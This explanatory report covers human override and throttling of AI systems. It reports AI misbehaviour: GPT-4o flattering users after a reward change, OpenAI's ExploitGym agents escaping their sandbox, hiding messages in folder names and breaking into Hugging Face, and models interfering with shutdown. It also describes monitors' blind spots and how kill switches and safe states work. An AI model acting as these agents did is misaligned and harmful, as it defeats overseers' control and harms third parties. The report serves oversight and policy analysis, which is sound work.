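# Human override and throttling of AI systems while a training fix is prepared

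## Why stopping an AI is faster than repairing it

Human override and throttling let people keep control of a deployed AI system that has begun to behave dangerously while engineers correct it. An *override* is a human action that immediately overrules the system's own decisions by stopping it, redirecting it or taking over its task. For example, a driver overrides automatic cruise control by braking. A *throttle* is a temporary restriction on what, where, how fast or how independently the system may act, short of switching it off. For example, if a robot lawnmower starts cutting into the flower beds, its owner can throttle it by letting it run only on the middle of the lawn until the manufacturer sends a fix.

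People can usually stop or restrict an AI system within minutes or hours. Correcting what it learned takes days at best and sometimes months, because somebody has to find the cause, train the model further on new or corrected data, and test the result. In the meantime, the system is idle, restricted, or still doing harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that the model flattered them. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). OpenAI admitted to more serious behaviour in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), saying that the model had also validated users'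 doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to seek approval at the expense of everything else.

After watching usage and feedback for two days, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday 28 April it began a *rollback*, which means replacing the current version of a system with an earlier one. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version first, and The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave little detail beyond saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller diagnosis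 on 2 May but still called it an early assessment.

OpenAI trains a base model further on examples of good responses, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

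Part of the problem may not have come from training. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, a remark quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The software developer Simon Willison chose to believe that OpenAI's quick fix included deleting the line "Try to match the user's vibe", because OpenAI had not denied it, though it had not confirmed it either. Sunday night's edit removed a cause if the prompt contributed to the problem, but only masked the problem if the reward signals were entirely responsible.

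The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which check a model's answers to a fixed set of messages. It also did well in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Nothing in the deployment process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written standard for model behaviour discourages it and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because they measured users' approval, and the new reward signal had trained the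 model on users' approval. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

The rollback was quick but only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. It did not go back further because an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Their count does not distinguish between versions of the model, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of this harm a better rollback would have prevented.

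A correction made in training reached the public with GPT-5 on 7 August, 104 days after the April rollout finished. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than changes in training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On its offline test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new default model 0.052. In early live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements. The baseline is the GPT-4o in service that summer rather than the version withdrawn in April, so the 0.145 reflects the sycophancy that remained after the quick fixes. GPT-5 was a new product with its own schedule, and a repair aimed at sycophancy alone might have taken less than 104 days.

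At least one form of sycophancy has persisted despite that repair. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) reran 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Newer models mostly no longer abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, but they tailor their praise to the user's stated preference more strongly than models in the original study did.

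### Why there is no line of code to correct

Engineers write the rules in ordinary software, so when a rule is wrong, they can find the line, change it and know fairly well what the change will do. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a change to a caching setting that crippled YouTube for 13 minutes. The outage had an identifiable cause, and engineers could change the setting back.

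A trained model's behaviour comes from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusted over many examples. Usually no single parameter makes a model flatter users, and changing parameters to suppress one habit can disturb others. Engineers therefore have to adjust the examples, the reward signals and the weight given to each signal that produced the habit, then train the model again and check the result.

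A harmless case shows how indirect the link between a model's behavior and its cause in training can be. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when a check after the release of GPT-5.1 found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. Some months later, staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. They traced this to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style, which unintentionally tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The habit had also spread to conversations in which the user had not chosen that personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training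 and had picked up the habit. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool Codex.

Restricting an AI is much faster than repairing it because the restrictions sit outside the model's learned parameters. Engineers can change a stop button, a prompt, a speed limit or a map of permitted roads as they would any other software, even before they understand why the model went wrong.

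### The clocks of an incident

Engineers who run large online services already divide an outage into parts. Google Cloud treats the time to detect a fault and the time to repair it as separate quantities, next to the time between failures and the effect on users. For a trained system "time to repair" lumps together too many different kinds of work, and it helps to keep seven clocks:

- Detection runs from the first dangerous behaviour until the operator knows about it. OpenAI took about two days from the end of the rollout.
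- Override runs from the decision to intervene until the system has stopped or a person has control. Where the system has to stop, it should end up in a *safe state*, a condition in which people can hold it with acceptably low risk, like a lift standing at a floor with its doors open. Google's engineers recommend a "Big Red Button" for the same purpose in ordinary software. OpenAI never switched ChatGPT off.
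- Restriction runs until a throttle or some other *interim remedy* covers every copy of the system. An interim remedy lowers the risk at once while the final repair is still in development. A water company that tells households to boil their tap water while it mends the main is using one. OpenAI used a prompt edit and then a rollback.
- Diagnosis runs until engineers know the root cause, the fault which, if corrected, prevents the failure from recurring.
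- Retraining runs until a corrected model exists.
- Testing runs until there is enough evidence that the correction works and has broken nothing else.
- Deployment runs until the corrected version has replaced the faulty one everywhere.

These stages overlap. OpenAI was looking for the cause on the Monday while the rollback was still under way. Some stages may also have to be repeated, for instance if testing shows that the diagnosis was wrong.

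The gap between restricting an AI and repairing it is easy to see with robotaxis, because operators in the United States have to give the regulator dates. On 18 May 2026, seven driverless Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving the next day. It began sending out corrected software four weeks later, on 16 June, started to resume freeway service on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

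The gap between restricting the cars and repairing them was even wider for a fault that let Waymo's cars slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. On 20 April 2026, the same day an empty car drove into flood water, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 vehicles could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA classed this as an interim remedy. Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed its report on 6 May.

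### Counting the harm during a repair

The harm that accumulates while engineers work depends on how often the system errs, how much people use it and how long the repair takes:

expected errors = error rate × exposure × duration

A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each running 10 hours a day, runs for a total of 30,000 vehicle-hours a day. If the fleet makes one dangerous error per 10,000 vehicle-hours, it makes 3 a day, or 42 over a 14-day repair. If the operator imposes a restriction on the first day that removes 90% of the dangerous exposure, the fleet makes 0.3 dangerous errors a day, or 4.2 over the same 14 days.

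Adding the time before the restriction takes hold gives a more useful version. Let *r* be the error rate, *E* the daily exposure, *d* the days before the restriction, *f* the fraction of dangerous exposure it removes, and *t* the days of repair that follow:

expected errors = *r* × *E* × (*d* + (1 − *f*) × *t*)

If the operator needs four days to notice the fault and act, the fleet makes 12 errors before the restriction and 4.2 after it, so about three-quarters of the errors happen before the repair begins. Each day of delay adds 3 errors, as many as ten days of repair under the restriction. Halving the repair time prevents 21 errors in an unrestricted fleet but only about 2 in a restricted one. A good restriction therefore relieves the pressure to ship the first plausible fix and gives the operator time to diagnose and test properly.

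These figures are averages, and an average of 4.2 errors could still do a lot of harm. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through the fortnight without any is about 1.5%. In a real fleet they often won't be independent, because the cars run much the same software and meet the same roadworks. The seven Waymo cars, for example, all went wrong on a single day.

Even a low error rate can affect many people when a system has a large audience. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy episode. By the autumn it had 800 million, and when OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that this is 560,000 people. The figure does not show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but it does show how many vulnerable people even a brief fault could reach.

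The least certain number in the calculation is usually *f*, because an operator has to choose the restriction before the diagnosis is complete and so has to guess where the danger is. If the restriction in the hypothetical example removes only 50% of the dangerous exposure, the fortnight brings 21 errors instead of 4.2. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving once, in April 2026, after six events in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's recall file, that restriction applied until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to freeway closures. The seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones the following month, and this time Waymo kept the restriction in place until it could identify and address the root causes.

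## Deciding to step in: evidence, authority and law

Waymo could be sure something was wrong when seven of its cars drove into construction lanes in one day. Operators often have weaker evidence, such as an alarm from monitoring software, and must decide whether to pause a system before they know if the alarm is correct.

### When an alarm justifies a pause

A pause costs money whether or not the alarm is true, because work stops and users have to wait. It prevents harm only if the alarm is true. An operator should therefore pause when

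*p* × *L* > *C*

Pausing is right when *p*, the probability that the alarm is true, exceeds *C* / *L*, where *C* is the cost of pausing and *L* is the loss that a pause would prevent if the alarm is true. If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $5 million, pausing is right at any probability above 1%.

People can easily overestimate *p* by confusing it with the accuracy of the alarm. Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, and 1 in 1,000 of its sessions is dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are true.

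About eleven in twelve alarms will therefore be false, but staff should still pause the agent at every one, because over the 100,000 sessions the pauses cost about $54 million and prevent $450 million in losses. This is hard to keep up, since people who have just dealt with eleven false alarms tend to dismiss the twelfth.

Whether an alarm justifies a pause depends heavily on how common danger is. If only 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous, the same monitor produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The probability that an alarm is true falls to 0.9%, and a pause is no longer justified. The catch rate matters less for this decision. If the monitor catches only half of the dangerous sessions at the earlier, higher rate of danger, about 5% of its alarms are true. Each alarm still justifies a pause, but the other half of the dangerous sessions continue undetected.

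Real monitors can be that weak. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, in ten trials against 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's automated monitoring missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time. If the misses were random, a monitor with a 50% catch rate would miss a given attack in all ten trials only about once in a thousand. Anthropic's monitoring evidently had blind spots that running it again would not remove.

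Adding a second, different monitor might help. In the invented example, one with the same accuracy would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous sessions the first had flagged, but only about 10 of the 999 harmless ones. The probability that a session is dangerous would rise from 8% when only the first monitor's result is known to 89% when both have flagged it. This works only if the two make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both look for the same warning signs.

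Staff can also investigate before they pause. If they always reach the right answer, this saves $50,000 on each of the 999 false alarms, but the damage continues while they investigate the 90 true ones. The two effects cancel out if the delay adds $555,000 to the damage from each true alarm. Staff should check first if the system does harm slowly enough to keep the added damage below that amount, and otherwise pause first and check afterwards.

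### Four ways to get a stop wrong

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, to look for ways a control action could lead to an accident. People can fail to take the action, take it when it is needless and harmful, take it at the wrong time, or hold it for the wrong duration. The formula above helps with missing and needless pauses but doesn't show how long a pause should last.

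OpenAI made three of these errors in the summer of 2026 while testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models were not serving customers, but the staff monitoring them faced the same decision as any operator. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents tried to find and exploit software flaws from inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They had access to Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, and turned it into a message board where they could help one another.

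On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network for open connections. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, which were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test run did not have to stop. By then *p* was close to 1, because responders had confirmed that the alarm was real. OpenAI doesn't explain the staff's reasoning, but they seem to have underestimated *L*, the loss that a pause would prevent.

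A week later the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. After finding on 5 July that agents had gained administrator control of it, responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. They soon rebuilt the message board by writing messages into folder names. The pause was too short because OpenAI had closed particular holes in the network without changing how the agents responded to obstacles.

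Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until a new alert on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. It linked its agents to the break-in the next day. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

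Waiting made the eventual stop much more disruptive. On 27 June, OpenAI could have paused one test run. It later halted all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the break-in and partly because of what its next model could do. OpenAI acknowledges significant cost and delays to its research in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

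OpenAI had other chances to step in besides the decision on 27 June. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Together, the observation in May, the alert in June and the outage in July were far stronger evidence than any one of them, but combining them required someone who knew about all three.

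### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the break-in, OpenAI expanded its use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and its actions for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around security. The most severe alerts now page security and research staff at any hour. Staff may end the experiment immediately, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

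The new rule reverses the burden of proof. In June the test continued because nobody had made a convincing case for stopping it. Under the new rule it would have stopped if the monitoring had classed the alert as one of the most severe, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. On-call staff also no longer have to estimate the possible loss in the middle of the night. The drawback is more needless pauses, and OpenAI has not said how many to expect.

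Thirty minutes may still be too long. On 11 July, agents uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. Within 29 minutes, at 05:04, an agent had posted credentials from Hugging Face's production systems on the message board, where any of the other agents could get them. To stop this in time, a person would have needed an earlier warning, or would have had to pause first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. It eventually aims to shut tests down without any human involvement in severe cases.

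OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have given such a warning, paging the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this claim. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, but Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate "key findings", but does not say whether these included this claim.

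The claim also calls for caution because OpenAI used hindsight from its review of the incident to make its monitoring techniques better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the monitoring now in service includes those improvements, OpenAI has tested it on the same incident it learned from. A fairer test would use incidents that the developers had not seen and count false alarms as well as detections. The claim is also only about detection, and a warning does not ensure that staff will step in. The security team received a genuine warning two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

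OpenAI is writing a protocol that specifies which teams must respond when a model misbehaves, and who may pause the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The decision to restart matters as much as the decision to stop, given how quickly the agents got out again after 7 July. OpenAI has not published the names or ranks of the people who will hold these powers.

### Who must stop a system in the European Union

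An operator who applies the decision rule honestly may still pause too rarely, because other people often bear most of the loss. Suppose the company in the example would pay only 5% of the $5 million, or $250,000. A $50,000 pause would then be worthwhile to the company only if the alarm had at least a 20% chance of being true. It would ignore an alarm with an 8% chance of being true, even though pausing would be right once everyone's losses were counted. This is the main economic reason for a law that sets out when operators must stop, or lets somebody else stop them.

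The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These powers are of little use if employees are afraid to use them, so Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

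The duties to act are in other articles. If a provider has reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. If a deployer has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. "Reason to consider" requires much less than proof, which suits decisions made before anyone has diagnosed the fault. National authorities can also order a correction, withdrawal or recall under Article 79, normally within 15 working days. That is quick for a regulator, but in one incident agents stole credentials in under half an hour.

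The duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because many people use it, so Article 14 would not ordinarily have covered the flattering version of GPT-4o. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such products, and Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models that a company keeps for its own use are harder to regulate. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules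 may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

Algorithmic trading is subject to a narrower rule. Since January 2018, an EU regulation (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589) has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets they are connected to. A firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must always have access to the function or be able to contact someone who does.

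The trading rule is easier to follow than Article 14 because it specifies what has to stop and who must be reachable. It can be that specific because an unexecuted order is easy to define and cancel. The kill function does not undo completed trades, so a firm that stops a faulty algorithm may still hold a large position it never meant to buy.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in general. When members of the House proposed one in July 2026, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework, which left AI governed by state laws and statutes written for other purposes. Car regulators can force a recall, for example, but no agency has an equivalent power over a language model.

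Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The incident gave the bill publicity and urgency, but Lieu's office had drafted it before OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in. The copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting date of 13 July, a week earlier. The news agency Anadolu nevertheless called OpenAI's disclosure the bill's immediate catalyst.

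The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would bind companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would exempt systems provided only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

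The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. The companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

The bill also lists graduated measures for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model down, limit access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. In this report's terms, the list includes throttles and rollbacks as well as overrides. The department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take these measures, but it could decide not to. It would also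 have to consider whether the measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The department could order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
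- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's text is narrower than its sponsors' description, in which the power applies to any system that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Under the text, the officials would need to identify an incident that had already happened, so even strong evidence that a system is about to kill people would not be enough by itself. This requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because the incident could be concealment or loss of control, which can happen well before anybody gets hurt.

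The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. The department would then have five days to respond, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. These provisions are consistent with the decision rule for dangerous cases, which has the operator stop the system before disputing the need to stop it.

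Breaking the general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine would be ruinous for a company near the $500 million threshold, because its system earns only about $1.4 million a day. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could pay the fine out of revenue and keep defying the order. The government would then have to rely on its other remedy, taking the company to court.

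The bill has no provision on how long an order lasts or what evidence would end it. Officials could lift an order too early and repeat OpenAI's mistake of 7 July, or leave it in place and keep a repaired system out of use for months.

### Arguments over the bill

Congressman Ted Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as financial transactions and cyber operations, and that powerful systems may resist human intervention. He concludes that the government should have clear authority to shut down a rogue system, and that companies should have to keep the means of doing so. His office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* reproduces an article that includes a simpler version of the argument, from a BBC Newsnight interview, that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

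The events at OpenAI support part of this case. Staff at a leading company saw the danger and let the test continue, harming another company that had no say in the decision. But OpenAI was able to stop the test once it decided to. It lacked the judgment to stop in time, and a requirement to keep a working switch would not have supplied that judgment.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have applied. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they entered Hugging Face's servers. If Congress wants the bill to cover such cases, it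 would be safer to say so in the text than to leave the question to a court during an emergency.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides to use a kill switch, what it turns off and when using it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name a decision-maker, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

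It is much weaker on when to step in. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario contains no minimum level of harm. Read literally, the definition might include a chatbot whose developers unintentionally trained it to flatter users by rewarding it for winning their approval. The proportionality requirement would limit how officials could respond, but they would still have a great deal of discretion over a product that millions of people use. A court could review an order only after it had taken effect.

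Defining what the switch turns off is a technical problem as well as a legal one. Axios notes that powerful systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down from a single point. A successful shutdown would also stop anything businesses and public services had built on the model. The bill would require companies to warn users about an order only as far as practicable.

Speed is another limitation. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days, and a company could take 15 days to report a covered incident, so an order from Washington would come too late for an incident that short unless officials had learned of it some other way. The power would be more useful against a danger that lasts for weeks because a company refuses to withdraw its model. In a fast incident, the company's on-call staff would still have to decide whether to step in.

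### Where the bills stand

By late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Congressman Ted Lieu had argued in August that it needed to pass that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November he was still pressing for a vote before the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

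Its closest rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The government could then act on a forecast without waiting for an incident. This would make the bill more useful for preventing a first disaster, but officials would also be more likely to stop something harmless. The government would also license independent organisations to assess AI companies, which would provide evidence for such forecasts.

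Trahan is now rewriting it. The original would have stopped states from imposing certain new obligations on AI developers, but her outline of 19 November would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Other proposals were at an earlier stage in September. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop ways to discover, track and control AI agents. An operator needs that information before it can stop an agent, but the proposal as announced was for guidelines rather than a power to order a shutdown. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a permanent ban on developing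 or deploying "superintelligence". On 16 September, WLRN listed both proposals as not yet formally introduced. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill that day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, the proposed ban or a separate safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley.

President Trump opposed stronger regulation that month and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Moran will help lead a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members intend to assess the causes of AI malfunctions as they happen and advise Congress on its response. A kill switch bill now has better prospects in the House than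 it had in July, but it would still need Trump's signature.

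## Stopping the AI and reaching a safe state

To stop an AI system, staff have to find every running copy, cut off its access to other systems and cancel any actions it has already started. They also need to know what state the system will be in afterwards, because some systems are more dangerous switched off than running.

### Stopping an agent step by step

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent starts paying forged invoices. A complete stop has six steps:

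1. Block new work. Staff close the queue from which the agent takes invoices.
2. Halt work in progress. They end every running copy of the agent, including any helper agents it has started, and note which tasks are half finished.
3. Revoke credentials. They cancel the passwords, keys and access tokens that let the agent into the bank account. This also disarms any copy they missed in step 2. Some tokens keep working until they expire, even after staff close the account that issued them, so the bank may have to block those separately.
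4. Deal with queued actions. A payment that the agent scheduled for tomorrow will go out tomorrow unless somebody cancels it at the bank.
5. Confirm the stop. Staff watch the bank's records and the network traffic for further activity. The agent's own status page is poor evidence, since the fault may have affected that too.
6. Record the state. They save the logs, the agent's memory, the exact versions of the model and prompt, and the list of unfinished tasks. Engineers will need all of this to find the cause.

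The order can change. If money is leaving the account every second, staff should revoke the credentials first. If switching off a computer would erase the agent's memory, they can disconnect the computer from the network and leave it on until they have copied the memory.

Staff under pressure are most likely to skip confirming that the AI has stopped, but a reported shutdown can be incomplete, as OpenAI's was after the Hugging Face break-in.

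### Keeping the stop out of the AI's reach

A stop should work without the AI's cooperation. Typing "stop" into the agent's prompt can fail because an agent stuck in a loop may never read the message, and a model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may treat it as an obstacle. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

The company can control the agent's payments by placing a separate program, called a gateway, between the agent and the bank. The gateway holds the bank password and forwards the agent's payment instructions, so staff can stop all payments by closing it. The agent must not be able to change the gateway's settings. OpenAI's agents, for example, could have disabled any stop switch in Artifactory once they controlled it. The gateway should also run on separate computers, because an agent that overloaded shared ones could block the command to stop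 it.

Engineers can also make an agent's permission to act expire unless it is renewed. If the gateway accepts an agent's payments only while a staff-controlled system renews that permission every five minutes, an agent that staff can no longer reach will lose access within five minutes. However, a broken network link will also cut off access. That is acceptable for invoices, which can wait, but could be disastrous for a moving vehicle.

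### Where "off" is not safe

A robotaxi that cuts its motor on a freeway becomes an obstacle. It has to brake, signal and usually steer off the road to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Part of the automation must therefore keep working after the decision to stop.

Moving to a safe state can itself cause harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, when staying where it was would have been safer.

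An uncrewed ship days from port usually can't anchor because the water is too deep, so it drifts if its engine is off. Drifting at one knot, a ship 30 nautical miles upwind of a reef would hit it in 30 hours, well before a repair crew two days away could arrive. The ship's safe state is closer to slow, predictable sailing, with a simple autopilot keeping it clear of shipping lanes, its lights and transponder on, and somebody watching over a satellite link. It may have to stay in this state for days, so it needs reserve fuel. An armed naval drone would also have to disable its weapons without disabling its steering.

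After a trading system stops, the firm still has to deal with the trades the system completed. If the firm holds $100 million of one company's shares, a 3% fall while the system is off costs $3 million. Selling everything immediately could push the price down and make the loss worse. The firm reaches a safe state when no orders are outstanding, it knows exactly what it owns, and traders are reducing or hedging the position at a pace the market can absorb.

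Clinical tools differ in what counts as a safe state. Some insulin pumps use an algorithm to adjust the dose every few minutes. If the algorithm fails, the pump should return to a preset rate, because a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. Software that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can be turned off if the nurses know it is off. Otherwise, they may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the patient is well.

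### The Simplex architecture

The brakes, the autopilot and the preset insulin rate all have to work after the AI has failed. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a general design for this in the 1990s, called the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can prove safe
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified
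- a monitor, which switches from the complex controller to the simple one while the simple one can still prevent an accident

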